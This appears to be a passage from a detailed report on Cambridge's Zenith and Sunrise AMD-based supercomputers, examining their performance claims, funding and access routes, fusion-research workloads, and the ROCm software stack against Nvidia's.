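In January the government and the university promised a sixfold increase, but sources have applied the figure to three different things without giving a unit. The University of Cambridge applied it to AI Research Resource capacity at Cambridge, while insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) applied it to the power of the whole computing centre. By June, National Technology News was reporting the companies' statement that Zenith's chips deliver six times the performance of Dawn.

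The comparison below, in petaflops, assumes 576 accelerators in Zenith. It uses Intel's ratings for Dawn of about 839 teraflops per accelerator at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits.

| Measure | Dawn | Zenith | Zenith ÷ Dawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linpack result, 64-bit | 19.46 | 34.77 | 1.8 |
| Theoretical peak, 64-bit | 53.85 | 46.16 | 0.9 |
| Theoretical peak, 16-bit | 859 | 1,450 | 1.7 |
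| Theoretical peak, 8-bit | 1,718 | 2,899 | 1.7 |
| Dawn at 16 bits, Zenith at 4 bits | 859 | 5,798 | 6.7 |

Zenith is less than twice as fast as Dawn on every like-for-like measure, and its theoretical 64-bit peak is lower. It has a little over half as many accelerators, but each is about three times as fast as Dawn's on Linpack and in 16-bit arithmetic.

A factor of six appears only when the two machines are compared at different precisions. The whole of Zenith at 4 bits is 6.7 times as fast as the whole of Dawn at 16. A single MI355X at 8 bits is almost exactly six times as fast as one of Dawn's accelerators at 16, which may be where the number came from, though this is a guess. Dawn's chips have no fast 4-bit arithmetic, so someone who can compress a finished model to 4 bits without spoiling its answers would see a gain of about that size in raw calculation. The gain does not extend to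 simulation, or to most training, which needs 16 or 8 bits.

Counting Dawn and Zenith together, as the January wording about capacity at Cambridge allows, does not account for the sixfold claim. Their combined total is 2.8 times Dawn's on Linpack and 2.7 times at 16 bits. Untested nodes cannot explain the gap either, because Zenith would need 2,048 accelerators in 256 nodes to be six times as fast as Dawn at 16 bits, and those would cost about £137 million at Sunrise's price.

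### The "largest AI-for-science platform"

The Research Computing Service introduced Zenith in June as "the UK's largest AI-for-science platform", but Isambard-AI in Bristol is much bigger by any ordinary measure of size. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia superchips, according to the UK government, each combining a processor and an accelerator. It is 6.2 times as fast as Zenith on Linpack, based on TOP500 figures. Nvidia claims 21 exaflops of AI performance for it, or about 3.9 petaflops a chip, which is roughly the company's figure for 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity. Zenith would have 5.8 exaflops on the same generous basis.

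UKRI also offers Isambard-AI to researchers in what it calls AI for Science, a set of priority fields that includes medical research, materials and nuclear fusion. According to the University of Bristol's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, a project can receive up to 1.4 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI. An award of that size would occupy all 576 of Zenith's accelerators for more than three months.

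The University of Cambridge uses a longer version of the title that includes the aim of serving simulation and AI together, which is easier to defend because it describes a purpose. But Sunrise appears to have more nodes of the same design and also combines simulation with AI, though only for fusion research. The title holds if it means the largest British machine designed for both kinds of work and open to many fields of science, a category with few competitors.

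The choice of chip also favours AI researchers over those who run simulations. The MI355X does 32 times as many calculations at 16 bits as at 64, compared with 16 times for Dawn's accelerator. AMD argued in June that simulation still depends on 64-bit arithmetic when it introduced a different accelerator, the MI430X, which it expects to exceed 200 teraflops at 64 bits, two and a half times the speed of Zenith's chip. France has chosen the MI430X for its first exascale machine. Climate and plasma modellers still gain from Zenith, as the Linpack result shows.

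### One machine, two programmes

Varsity reports that £16 million of the £36 million came from the science department, DSIT, and £20 million from UKRI. Zenith also serves two programmes. The acknowledgement that Cambridge asks researchers to print in their papers lists one grant under the AI Research Resource and another under the National Compute Resource (NCR), UKRI's programme of supercomputers for science in general. ITPro reports that UKRI's programme launched four such resources with a combined £76 million.

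DSIT's share of the money probably pays for AI research and UKRI's for the NCR. Neither funder has confirmed this or said how they divide the machine's time. If they divide it in proportion to funding, AI Research Resource users get about 44% and NCR users 56%.

If the 576 accelerators ran without a break for a year, they would supply about 5 million GPU hours. Over four years, Paul Calleja's figure for a generation of hardware, the £36 million comes to roughly £1.80 an hour, before electricity and staff. A standard award of 10,000 hours is therefore worth about £18,000 in equipment. If AI research has 44% of the machine, its share would cover about 220 such awards a year.

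This is a fairly small pool for SAIL. A hospital service that kept one node running all year would use 70,000 GPU hours, or seven standard awards, including the time it sat idle. Ten such services would take a seventh of Zenith. The lab could reduce the GPU hours each service uses by putting several small models on one node.

### Who can use it

The Research Computing Service runs Zenith but doesn't choose its users. Its guide directs new users to outside bodies, under a heading about DSIT and UKRI allocation. Reserving a share of the machine for SAIL would therefore need the funders' agreement.

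The AI Research Resource has two standing routes to the machine. Gateway, the general route, is the 10,000-hour scheme described earlier. UKRI intends it for newcomers to AI supercomputers and for people who want to test their code before applying for a larger allocation. Rapid Access gives UK-registered small and medium-sized businesses 20,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI and Zenith to work on an AI product they have not yet put on the market. As with Gateway, the hours must be used within three months and come with no funding. On Zenith alone, they would occupy three nodes for five weeks.

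A company with a finished product gets nothing from Rapid Access. All projects must take place in the UK and aim to bring benefits there. A start-up owned by a foreign company could still meet that condition, since it concerns where the work happens and who benefits.

Successful applicants accept an invitation through Cambridge's online portal, set up two-factor authentication and wait for staff to confirm their access. They can then send jobs to the queue or open an interactive session on a node, both of which use up their hours. These steps are routine for a computational physicist, but a hospital team would probably want somebody to do them on its behalf. SAIL could provide that help even if it owned no accelerators.

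### From launch to service

In January the university expected the extra computing power "as early as spring". The official launch came on 10 June and the first TOP500 result later that month, but outside users could not use the nodes until August, when Cambridge opened an early access service. Operators normally use such a period to find faults while a limited number of people run real work. The plan was to start full production in the fourth quarter of 2026.

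It is unclear whether Zenith has formally entered production. UKRI added it to its standing access routes in October, so researchers can now apply through the usual process. Cambridge's user guide still describes it as newly launched and mentions early access but no start of production. The guide appears to have been revised since July, because it refers to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which was created that month.

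Zenith went from launch to national service in about four months, compared with 20 months for Dawn. The access programme was already running when Zenith arrived, which probably helped.

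## Sunrise: the fusion energy machine

Cambridge's other new supercomputer, Sunrise, uses the same accelerators and servers as Zenith but is used only for fusion energy research. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) paid £45 million for it. The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), the public body that leads Britain's fusion research, owns it, and the University of Cambridge operates it. Other public bodies that want their own AI machine could copy this arrangement, and SAIL might help them do so.

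According to UKAEA's *SUNRISE* page, the machine has 672 accelerators, or 84 nodes of eight. It also has 192 servers, each with two 56-core Intel processors, for a total of 21,504 cores. UKAEA probably wanted so many because many older fusion programs run only on ordinary processors. Intel therefore remains a supplier to Cambridge, although AMD now supplies the accelerators.

Sunrise draws 1.4 megawatts. The accelerators can use 0.94 megawatts of that, which leaves about half a megawatt for the processors, network, storage and cooling. The £45 million also had to cover the Intel servers and the storage, so each accelerator node must have cost less than £540,000, the result of dividing the full sum by the number of accelerator nodes. At £500,000 a node, Zenith's £36 million would buy exactly 72 nodes, the number in its Linpack run.

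### One owner and one mission

Research groups compete for limited awards of time on Zenith, whereas UKAEA can give one team the whole of Sunrise. A week on the full machine provides about 113,000 GPU hours, more than eleven standard Zenith awards combined. UKAEA can also store decades of experimental records next to the accelerators, tune the system for a few important programs, and postpone other work when researchers need results for an experiment.

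Any hours on Sunrise that fusion researchers don't need may go unused while cancer and climate groups queue for Zenith. The University of Cambridge said it would help integrate Sunrise into the national computing programmes, which could let other scientists use the spare time. UKAEA invites enquiries about future use, but neither organisation has explained how outside access would work.

At the June launch, Paul Calleja of the Research Computing Service presented Sunrise as a demonstration of "mission focused Sovereign Compute Capability", according to the University of Cambridge. Calleja didn't define the phrase, but the ownership suggests it means British control over how the machine is used. A British public body decides who uses it and for what, a British university keeps it running, and no cloud company can raise the price or close the account. That control doesn't extend to manufacturing,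 since the main chips and the servers still come from American companies.

UKAEA was also an unusually well-prepared customer. According to the UK government's *£45M for UK’s first AI supercomputer to accelerate fusion energy*, it announced plans with Cambridge, Dell and Intel in 2023 to use supercomputers and AI in designing a prototype power plant. It had its own simulation programs, experimental data and a ministry willing to pay. A hospital trust usually has data but little of the rest. To repeat the Sunrise arrangement for health or local government, SAIL will have to supply much of what UKAEA already had.

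### What fusion researchers need to compute

A fusion power plant would join two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, to make helium and a neutron. The fuel has to be a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from their atoms. Dell puts the temperature at ten times that of the Sun's core. No solid container could hold such a gas, so machines called tokamaks confine it in a ring with magnetic fields. UKAEA runs one in Oxfordshire, MAST Upgrade, and Britain hopes to demonstrate fusion energy in the 2040s with a larger one called STEP. The government has assigned Sunrise to three main problems: turbulence, materials and tritium.

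Turbulent eddies in the plasma carry heat from the centre to the edge, and the reactions die out if too much escapes. Physicists predict the loss with the gyrokinetic equation, which tracks how many particles are at each position with each velocity. Position and velocity have three components each, for a total of six dimensions, but the particles circle the magnetic field lines so quickly that physicists can average over that motion, which leaves five.

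Even in five dimensions, with 100 grid points in each, the computer has to store 100⁵ = 10¹⁰ values, or 80 gigabytes at 64 bits, and update them all at every step. A single run can take weeks (Galletti, Paischer and colleagues, 2025, *5D Neural Surrogates for Nonlinear Gyrokinetic Simulations of Plasma Turbulence*), which is too slow for comparing hundreds of designs.

The materials problem comes from the neutrons, which carry four-fifths of the energy. They have no electric charge, so the magnetic field doesn't hold them and they fly into the walls. There they knock atoms out of place, and the metal gradually swells or turns brittle. Each collision lasts trillionths of a second, but the damage builds up over the life of the plant. No single simulation can cover both timescales, so researchers have to link several models that work at different scales.

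Tritium is a difficult fuel to obtain because it is radioactive, with a half-life of 12.3 years, and hardly occurs in nature. Each fusion reaction releases 17.6 million electronvolts, so a plant producing one gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium a year. The plant would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which can produce tritium when it absorbs a neutron.

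The margin for breeding enough tritium is thin because each reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, and some neutrons escape while the steel absorbs others. Designers can add lead or beryllium, which can release two neutrons when a fast one hits. Programs check whether a design breeds enough tritium by simulating many neutrons moving along random paths. The random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of neutrons, so an answer ten times as precise takes a hundred times as much computing. UKAEA intends Sunrise to support LIBRTI, a British programme that develops tritium-breeding technology.

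These problems also affect each other. For example, heat from the plasma changes the stresses in the structure, and magnetic forces add to them. In Computer Weekly's *Sunrise, a supercomputer for nuclear fusion research*, Rob Akers, who directs UKAEA's computing programmes, said that the organisation worries about "black swans", failures that appear only when the parts act together. UKAEA has not previously been able to simulate the combined system at scale.

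### Fast models trained on slow ones

Researchers use AI mainly to build surrogates, fast neural networks that they train to imitate slow simulations and then test on runs held out from training. Akers said that a finished surrogate can run on a workstation or a laptop. Sunrise would therefore do the heavy computation once, and an engineer at a small company could use the result without needing time on Sunrise.

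Galletti and colleagues from UKAEA and Linz, Austria, tried this on turbulence before Sunrise existed. They trained a network on the full five-dimensional state of the plasma to predict how that state evolves, and could calculate the heat flow and electric potential from the prediction. For a single step, the network was about 100 times as fast as the numerical programs.

If that gain held throughout, a two-week run would take about three and a half hours. But a network simulating a long run starts each step from its own previous prediction, so small errors can build up. If designers had to stop and correct the network along the way, the overall speed-up would be smaller than the speed-up for single steps.

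A later study, *Machine learning surrogates for multi-geometry EDGE2D-EIRENE studies of MAST Upgrade* (2026), gives a better idea of the errors. It concerns the edge of the plasma, where heat and particles leave the tokamak. EDGE2D-EIRENE is a pair of linked programs, one for the plasma and one for the uncharged atoms and molecules around it. The simulations covered three shapes of the exhaust region and varied the supplies of deuterium and nitrogen. Operators inject the nitrogen to radiate heat away before it reaches the wall.

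The surrogate is a simple network of fully connected layers. It predicts twelve quantities, and the researchers used the same structure and training procedure for all of them, without tuning them for any one quantity. For comparison, they fitted an ordinary linear regression to the same inputs. The regression's typical errors were between 3 and 12.2 times as large as the network's. For ten of the twelve quantities, the regression explained less than 90% of the variation in the simulated results.

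Linear regression is a weak baseline for such an irregular problem. Still, the result is encouraging for a lab like SAIL because it suggests that a group with good simulations can build a useful surrogate using standard methods, without a team of AI specialists. The errors are measured against the simulation, though, not the real tokamak, and the surrogate will reproduce any mistakes in how EDGE2D-EIRENE models the plasma edge.

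The harder problem is that the network learned from MAST Upgrade conditions, so researchers shouldn't rely on its predictions for a much larger machine, which is what UKAEA wants Sunrise to help design. Akers hopes to build digital twins, detailed computer copies of a tokamak that researchers keep checking against experiments, and use them to "take a giant leap" towards equipment that nobody has built. The researchers will need to run new, slow simulations of the unfamiliar conditions, which is a good reason to have a supercomputer as well as surrogates.

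UKAEA acknowledges that models trained on one tokamak can perform poorly on another. On 14 September 2026, it announced a declaration of intent with the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, a US government laboratory (*UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic*). The two will explore linking Sunrise with Princeton's STELLAR-AI system so that they can train the same models on data from MAST Upgrade and Princeton's NSTX-U. Both are compact tokamaks of similar design, so their data is easier to combine, but adding NSTX-U widens the range of conditions less than adding a very different machine would.

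### Why 6.76 exaflops is also 34.77 petaflops

Sunrise's headline speed of 6.76 exaflops works out to 10.06 petaflops for each of its 672 accelerators. AMD rates the chip at this speed for 4-bit and 6-bit numbers, and for 8-bit numbers with sparsity, when the chip can skip some of the zeros. Computer Weekly's *Nuclear Fusion HPC*, a podcast with Akers, describes the figure as 8-bit performance, so UKAEA probably means the speed with sparsity. Without sparsity, an 8-bit program could reach at most 3.4 exaflops.

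Sunrise scored 34.77 petaflops on Linpack, the 64-bit test, which ranked it 67th in the world in June 2026. The headline figure is about 194 times as large because of five separate differences whose effects multiply.

| Difference | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| 16-bit numbers instead of 64-bit | 32 |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 2 |
| Counting the skipped zeros | 2 |
| 84 nodes instead of the 72 that the Linpack entry implies | 1.17 |
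| Theoretical peak instead of a measured result | 1.3 |

The first three factors come from the design of the chip. Multiplying two long numbers means combining every digit of one with every digit of the other, so the circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, and many short multipliers fit in the space of one long one. Short numbers also take less time to fetch from memory. The last two factors are smaller and concern the test. If all 84 nodes ran as well as the 72, Sunrise would reach about 40.6 petaflops. Akers's figure of around 50 petaflops at 64 bits is close to the accelerators' theoretical peak of 52.8.

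The lower figure matters more for simulating a plasma. Suppose a program updates the plasma's energy a million times. At 64 bits, each rounding changes the value by at most about one part in 10¹⁶, so the total rounding error stays below one part in a billion even if every rounding goes the same way. At 16 bits, each rounding can change the value by 0.05%, and 2,000 of them could ruin the answer. At 8 bits, adding 1% to a number leaves it unchanged after rounding. Akers said more generally that simulations run forward in time must not drift and must preserve certain physical quantities.

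Low precision is useful for language models, and UKAEA plans to build specialised ones that let engineers search document archives going back decades. Surrogates fall between low precision and 64-bit arithmetic, since researchers usually train networks at 16 or 32 bits. But the slow simulations have to come first, and Akers said that UKAEA cannot give up 64-bit arithmetic because the AI will use its results.

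For most of Sunrise's fusion work, its Linpack result of 34.77 petaflops is the better guide to its speed, but even that is an overestimate. Linpack keeps the arithmetic units unusually busy, whereas many physics programs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

### Where it stands and when it started

Sources disagree about where the machine is. Computer Weekly's *UK Atomic Energy Authority readies fusion simulation AI supercomputer* reported in March that Culham Campus, UKAEA's main site in Oxfordshire, would house it. In the June ranking, Meuer and colleagues also list the town as Culham, but name the site "UKAEA - University of Cambridge". Other descriptions are vaguer. Dell puts Sunrise in the "Oxbridge innovation corridor", which includes both Culham and Cambridge. In *StackHPC at ISC*, Telfer, Taylor and colleagues (2026), whose company supplied the machine's software,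 place it at UKAEA and Cambridge University together.

Sunrise is more likely to be in a data centre in Cambridge than at Culham. The March report closely follows the announcement in which the government calls Sunrise a first step towards an AI zone at Culham but doesn't say that the machine will be there. The town in the ranking may be the owner's address. The strongest evidence is Culham Campus' *£45 million ‘Sunrise’ AI supercomputer to power new AI Growth Zone*, in which the campus managers write of connecting infrastructure "like Sunrise" with the expertise and facilities on their site. They don't say that the supercomputer will be in one of their buildings, though they would have every reason to mention it. Cambridge also already had the staff and cooling for these servers, and only three months separated the announcement from the planned start. This evidence doesn't prove that the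 machine is in Cambridge, but fusion researchers at Culham could use it remotely if it is.

In March, the government was aiming to have Sunrise running in June, and Cambridge planned to "power up" the machine that month. The later Culham page gives October. Both dates can be right if engineers switched Sunrise on in June and spent the summer testing it. Zenith, which has the same operators, followed much the same course.

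The June ranking doesn't prove that Sunrise was running by then, because Sunrise's result is identical to Zenith's and may come from Zenith's nodes. The best available date for the start of research is therefore October 2026, but that was a forecast. UKAEA's page on Sunrise describes the machine's research in the future tense, and by early December UKAEA had not announced a first result.

### The Culham AI Growth Zone

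An AI Growth Zone is an area where the government promises data centre developers faster planning decisions and power connections. The government chose Culham as the first one. Computer Weekly reports that the 2026 fusion strategy set aside £125 million to develop the zone, including the £45 million for Sunrise. UKAEA calls Sunrise the first phase of the computing the zone will need.

Sunrise is a small first phase by the standards of commercial AI. In the Lanarkshire growth zone in Scotland, the American company CoreWeave is building a 500-megawatt site, with about 360 times Sunrise's power. If Sunrise is in Cambridge, its contribution to Culham so far is computing time for the fusion researchers there, and the data centres that would make Culham an AI zone have not yet been built.

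## The software: ROCm, StackHPC and what "open" means

AMD's main technical promise for SAIL is "open and interoperable AI infrastructure". AMD plans to build it from its own chips, its ROCm software and cloud-native technologies, which let operators divide a large machine into separate systems on request. If AMD succeeds, a hospital could develop a tool at Cambridge and later run it on another maker's hardware. Zenith already combines AMD's chips and ROCm with StackHPC's cloud software, so it is possible to check how open and interoperable each layer is.

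### From a line of Python to the chip

Neural networks spend much of their time multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. A researcher can request a multiplication with one line of PyTorch. PyTorch passes the job to a mathematics library of kernels, which are small programs that run on the accelerator. The library picks a kernel that suits the size and precision of the matrices. A compiler has translated that kernel into instructions for a particular chip. The driver loads the kernel, and the chip runs it. If the job needs several accelerators, a communication library exchanges results between them.

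| Layer | Nvidia | AMD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch |
| Language for kernels | CUDA C++ | HIP |
| Matrix library | cuBLAS | rocBLAS, hipBLASLt |
| Communication library | NCCL | RCCL |
| Compiler | nvcc | amdclang |

According to TOP500, Zenith's Linpack run used amdclang, rocBLAS, Open MPI and Rocky Linux. Open MPI and Rocky Linux are free software that belongs to neither AMD nor Dell.

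The choice of kernel can greatly affect speed. Engineers from Meta and AMD explain why in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on moving Meta's AI training to AMD chips. A kernel divides the result into tiles, and each of the chip's compute units works on one tile at a time. Zenith's MI355X has 256 units. A result of 8,192 × 8,192 numbers makes 1,024 tiles of 256 × 256, which is exactly four rounds of work. With one more tile along each side, there are 1,089 tiles and the chip needs five rounds, so 6% more output takes 25% longer. A good library avoids this waste by choosing another tile size or dividing the leftover work among the units. Nvidia and its users have done this kind of tuning for years, and much of CUDA's advantage comes from it.

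### CUDA and HIP

A program becomes tied to Nvidia when its programmers write their own kernels in CUDA or call Nvidia's libraries directly. ROCm is AMD's replacement for the whole set of CUDA tools, and HIP is its replacement for the CUDA language. The two languages are so alike that much of the translation is changing names. For example, cudaMalloc, which reserves memory on an accelerator, becomes hipMalloc. AMD provides free tools that make these changes automatically, and programmers can compile the resulting HIP code for either company's chips.

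A translated program usually works but may run slowly. Nvidia's chips run threads, the parallel strands of a program, in groups of 32, while the MI355X runs them in groups of 64. A kernel written for groups of 32 can leave half of each AMD group idle.

Meta's engineers found a more serious problem in a kernel that checks for invalid entries in a table. Each thread added the errors it had found to one shared counter. The engineers were using the MI350X, an air-cooled, lower-power version of Zenith's chip. Its compute units sit on eight separate pieces of silicon, which have to coordinate whenever a thread changes the counter, so thousands of threads waited for each other. The engineers rewrote the kernel so that each block of 1,024 threads first adds up its counts in pairs, which takes ten steps because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. One thread then adds the block's total to the shared counter. When 10% of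 the entries were invalid, this cut the kernel's running time from 9.0 milliseconds to 2.1.

Fixes like this, together with changes to the models, made training up to 1.5 times as fast as with a direct port. Meta now gives much of the work to AI agents. They compile the translated code, read the error messages and try corrections until it builds, and they can write substitutes for Nvidia libraries that have no AMD equivalent. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), a review of AMD's software published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, used Claude over a weekend to get the company's model-serving software running on AMD hardware.

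These examples come from companies with expert staff and modern AI code. Zenith has AMD's Fortran compiler, but Meta's and Anthropic's experience offers little guidance on converting an old Fortran climate model.

### A "cuda" program on Zenith

Most PyTorch users never write a kernel, so the move is much easier for them. A program written for Nvidia hardware usually selects the accelerator by requesting a device named "cuda". On Zenith, the same request selects an AMD chip. PyTorch's developers kept the name so that existing programs would need few changes or none. PyTorch doesn't accept "rocm" or "hip" as a device name, according to its *HIP (ROCm) semantics* (2021). The name "nccl" likewise selects AMD's communication library. The University of Cambridge tells Zenith's users that code written for Nvidia accelerators "generally runs unchanged", whereas Dawn's users had to change the device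 name to "xpu".

The program stays the same, but users have to install a build of PyTorch that contains kernels for the MI355X. Cambridge directs them to AMD's package index for it. Any add-on with its own CUDA kernels also needs an AMD version. Cambridge doesn't provide a central set of Python packages on Zenith, so each project has to install and maintain its own.

The most awkward limit is that torchrun, PyTorch's standard launcher, works on Zenith only within a single node. It starts one copy of the program for each accelerator and helps the copies connect to each other, but communication fails when a job spans several nodes. Users can start those jobs with srun or mpiexec instead, so the network can evidently carry the traffic. They may have to rewrite their launch scripts, and mpiexec also requires Cambridge's Open MPI module because the version that comes with the job scheduler doesn't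 work.

Cambridge's guide still listed the torchrun fault on 22 November 2026, and the university had not announced a fix. The guide has otherwise improved since August, when it had no PyTorch instructions. The fault won't affect many smaller projects, because one node's eight accelerators have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, enough to adapt most models that a hospital would consider.

PyTorch lists some smaller differences. For example, on AMD, programs can't adjust one of the memory caches for Fourier transforms, and code that checks the CUDA version may run the wrong branch. A research software engineer could deal with either in an afternoon, but someone without that help might not know where to look.

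### StackHPC's layer

PyTorch and ROCm run one user's program, while StackHPC's software divides the hardware among many users. StackHPC bases its systems on OpenStack, a free program that treats a room full of servers as a single pool. Operators can then create computers, networks and storage from the pool by issuing commands instead of moving cables.

OpenStack can divide the pool in two ways. Its Ironic component installs an operating system on a physical server and gives the user the whole machine, which suits large simulations that need full speed. OpenStack can also split a server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers and are easier to isolate and resize. StackHPC argued in a 2022 article for the trade association techUK that the same tools should manage both, because researchers increasingly need secure virtual systems as well as speed.

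StackHPC often runs Kubernetes on top of OpenStack. Kubernetes manages containers, which package a program with the other software it needs so that it runs the same way on different machines. Kubernetes can restart a container that crashes and add copies when demand rises, so it is more suitable than a job queue for a service that a hospital uses all day.

Researchers can order these systems from Azimuth, StackHPC's web portal. Its catalogue includes notebooks for data analysis, Kubernetes clusters and small private supercomputers with their own job schedulers. In slides for EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, StackHPC promises "No waiting for queues" on the private supercomputers, but they still need reserved hardware.

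Cambridge already uses the approach on CSD3, its general-purpose supercomputer. OpenStack and the ordinary job scheduler share one pool of hardware there, and staff can move servers between them as demand changes. Some OpenStack servers run isolated clusters for sensitive data, which is close to what SAIL would need for trusted research environments. The university's *Scientific OpenStack* page describes an OpenStack cloud called Arcus as the base for all the services the Research Computing Service deploys at its data centre.

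Nearly all of this software is open source. StackHPC describes the "entire stack" as open source in its slides, although it sometimes connects the stack to commercial products. A foundation governs OpenStack, and StackHPC says it is the third-largest contributor. Azimuth's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use it, change it and sell the result. If StackHPC raised its prices or went out of business, Cambridge could keep running the software and hire someone else to maintain it.

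Open code doesn't guarantee that a particular chip will work. StackHPC's earlier slides listed Azimuth support for Nvidia accelerators, but StackHPC didn't add support for AMD's until release 2026.7. Users who wanted to manage AMD chips through the portal had to wait for someone to write and test the code.

### How fast AMD trains models

AMD's earlier accelerators performed far below their specifications. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites independent tests in which the MI300X reached about 620 teraflops at 16-bit precision, less than half its advertised 1,307. It was slower than Nvidia's H100, even though the H100 had a lower rated performance. The survey attributes this to AMD's immature software.

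*AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) describes a similar gap in March. The researchers trained two kinds of image model, ResNet and ViT, on the MI300X and on Nvidia's H100 and H200. The AMD chip was generally slower, and its software often took up to 15 minutes to start training. PyTorch Lightning, a popular add-on, often defaults to slower, more exact arithmetic on AMD hardware. This may explain part of the gap, but the researchers had no time to isolate its effect.

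Results for the current generation are much better. Meta trained ten of its production recommendation models on both the MI350X and Nvidia's B200. Each comparison used the same batch size and the same number of accelerators, from 8 to 128. The AMD chips ran at 101.2% of Nvidia's speed on average (geometric mean). They were slower on six models, at worst 82%, and faster on four, at best 130%. Their larger memory also allows bigger batches, which raised one model from 94% to 110%.

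This doesn't prove that the two chips are equal. Meta limited the B200 to 750 watts so that air could cool it, while the MI350X could use 1,000, so the AMD chips did only about three-quarters as much work per watt allowed. AMD employees were among the paper's 58 authors, and few research groups could put as much effort into tuning. But Meta has added its improvements to the public versions of PyTorch and ROCm, so Cambridge's users can benefit without repeating the work.

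Matrix multiplication took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on AMD's MI350X as on Nvidia's B200. One cause is TF32, a shortened 32-bit format that many researchers use for training. The B200 has circuits for TF32, but the MI350X doesn't, so AMD's software imitates it with 16-bit numbers. The usual method splits each number into a main part and a small correction. The product (a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) is then approximately a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁, because a₂b₂ is small enough to ignore. The AMD chip therefore does three multiplications where Nvidia's does one. Recommendation models also depend heavily on looking up data in memory, where the AMD chip did well. Language models spend more of their time on matrix multiplication, so Meta's average may overstate AMD's performance on them.

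MLPerf, an industry benchmark, covers a wider range of models. Companies submit their own tuned results under common rules, and the training tests measure how long a system takes to reach a set accuracy. In one test from the June 2026 round, eight MI355X accelerators, the number in one Zenith node, took 86.8 minutes. Mujtaba reports on the hardware site Wccftech that eight of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators took 82.2 minutes and eight of its newer GB300s took 63.5. The round also included AMD's first MLPerf training entry on more than one node, so AMD's public record at that scale is short.

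Nvidia has since moved further ahead. Its new Vera Rubin system entered the tests in November, and *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Nvidia was the fastest in every training test and the only entrant with results for all of them. Koparkar works for Nvidia, but the results come from the shared benchmark.

### How fast AMD serves models

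AMD does better in some inference tests. In MLPerf's September 2026 inference benchmark, a cluster of 512 MI355X accelerators came first on the language model DeepSeek R1, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 entries had 288 accelerators each, so the result shows that AMD's chips can work together in large numbers, but not that each one is faster. Nvidia's GB300 led on another model, GPT-OSS 120B, in the 8- and 72-accelerator comparisons.

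SemiAnalysis ran a more realistic test in August, described in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). It recorded 393 sessions in which its staff used Claude Code, a programming agent. It removed the content but kept the timing and length of the requests, then replayed them on different accelerators. In the runs with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Much of the input repeats earlier parts of the session, so the result depends on how well the software stores and retrieves previous work, as well as on how fast the chip calculates.

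The MI355X initially matched the B200 in performance per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the B200 running vLLM, a free program for serving models. After 21 August, improvements to vLLM put the B200 ahead. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* calls the contest "a close race rather than a settled one". Only the software had changed, so a hospital shouldn't choose hardware based on one month's benchmark.

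The results for other models varied widely. With SGLang, another free serving program, Nvidia was up to five times as cost-efficient on GLM 5.3 and more than 20 times as fast on Qwen3.5. Those gaps appeared at demanding speeds of 150 and 90 tokens a second per user, respectively. AMD did much better with ATOM, its own serving program. On GLM 5.3, the MI355X with ATOM beat Nvidia's 72-accelerator GB300 racks on performance per dollar for part of the range.

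According to Quilici and colleagues, most AI laboratories don't want to use ATOM in production because it lacks many features. It would also fit poorly with the lab's promise of interoperability, since a service built around ATOM would need new serving software to move to Nvidia hardware. The lab could instead wait for AMD to add ATOM's improvements to vLLM and SGLang, which run on both AMD and Nvidia chips.

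One of AMD's weaknesses was that ROCm had no command for copying many pieces of data at once between the accelerator and ordinary memory, so vLLM had to copy them one at a time. AMD added the command in ROCm 7.14, and users following Cambridge's guide now install PyTorch for that version. The serving software still has to make good use of the command.

### Three meanings of "open"

"Open" can mean that anyone may read and change the source code, that programs run on several makers' chips, or that a customer is free to change supplier. Zenith's software is largely open source, but that doesn't guarantee the other two.

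| Part of Zenith | Open source? | Works with other makers' accelerators? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch | Yes | Yes, with a separate build for each |
| A user's HIP kernels | If the user publishes them | Nvidia's, though they may need retuning |
| rocBLAS and RCCL | Yes | No |
| OpenStack and Azimuth | Yes | Yes |
| MI355X chip | No | Not applicable |

Open source helps most when something breaks. Meta's engineers could inspect AMD's libraries, find out why they were slow and publish corrections. Nvidia supplies cuBLAS only in compiled form, so its customers can't do the same with that library. Shan and colleagues think this openness also helps AMD because AI agents can read and improve the code. However, they write that many of the most important parts of ROCm come from AMD's engineers in Shanghai. Cambridge is allowed to copy and change that code, but it would need people who understood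 it to maintain its own version.

Open-source software does not always run on different makers' chips. AMD's rocBLAS, for example, is open source but works only on AMD hardware. A PyTorch program that relies on Nvidia's closed cuBLAS can still move to AMD, because PyTorch will call a different library there. For most users, staying within PyTorch is therefore more important than having open code underneath.

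Data formats can also restrict where a model runs efficiently. The MI355X handles 4-bit numbers in MXFP4, an industry standard in which each block of 32 numbers shares an 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.25 bits per number. Nvidia's NVFP4 is more accurate but averages 4.5 bits per number, with a scale for every 16 numbers. Developers increasingly publish compressed models in NVFP4, which Zenith's chips can't process directly. Users can convert such a model or start from a less compressed version, but they should then recheck its answers.

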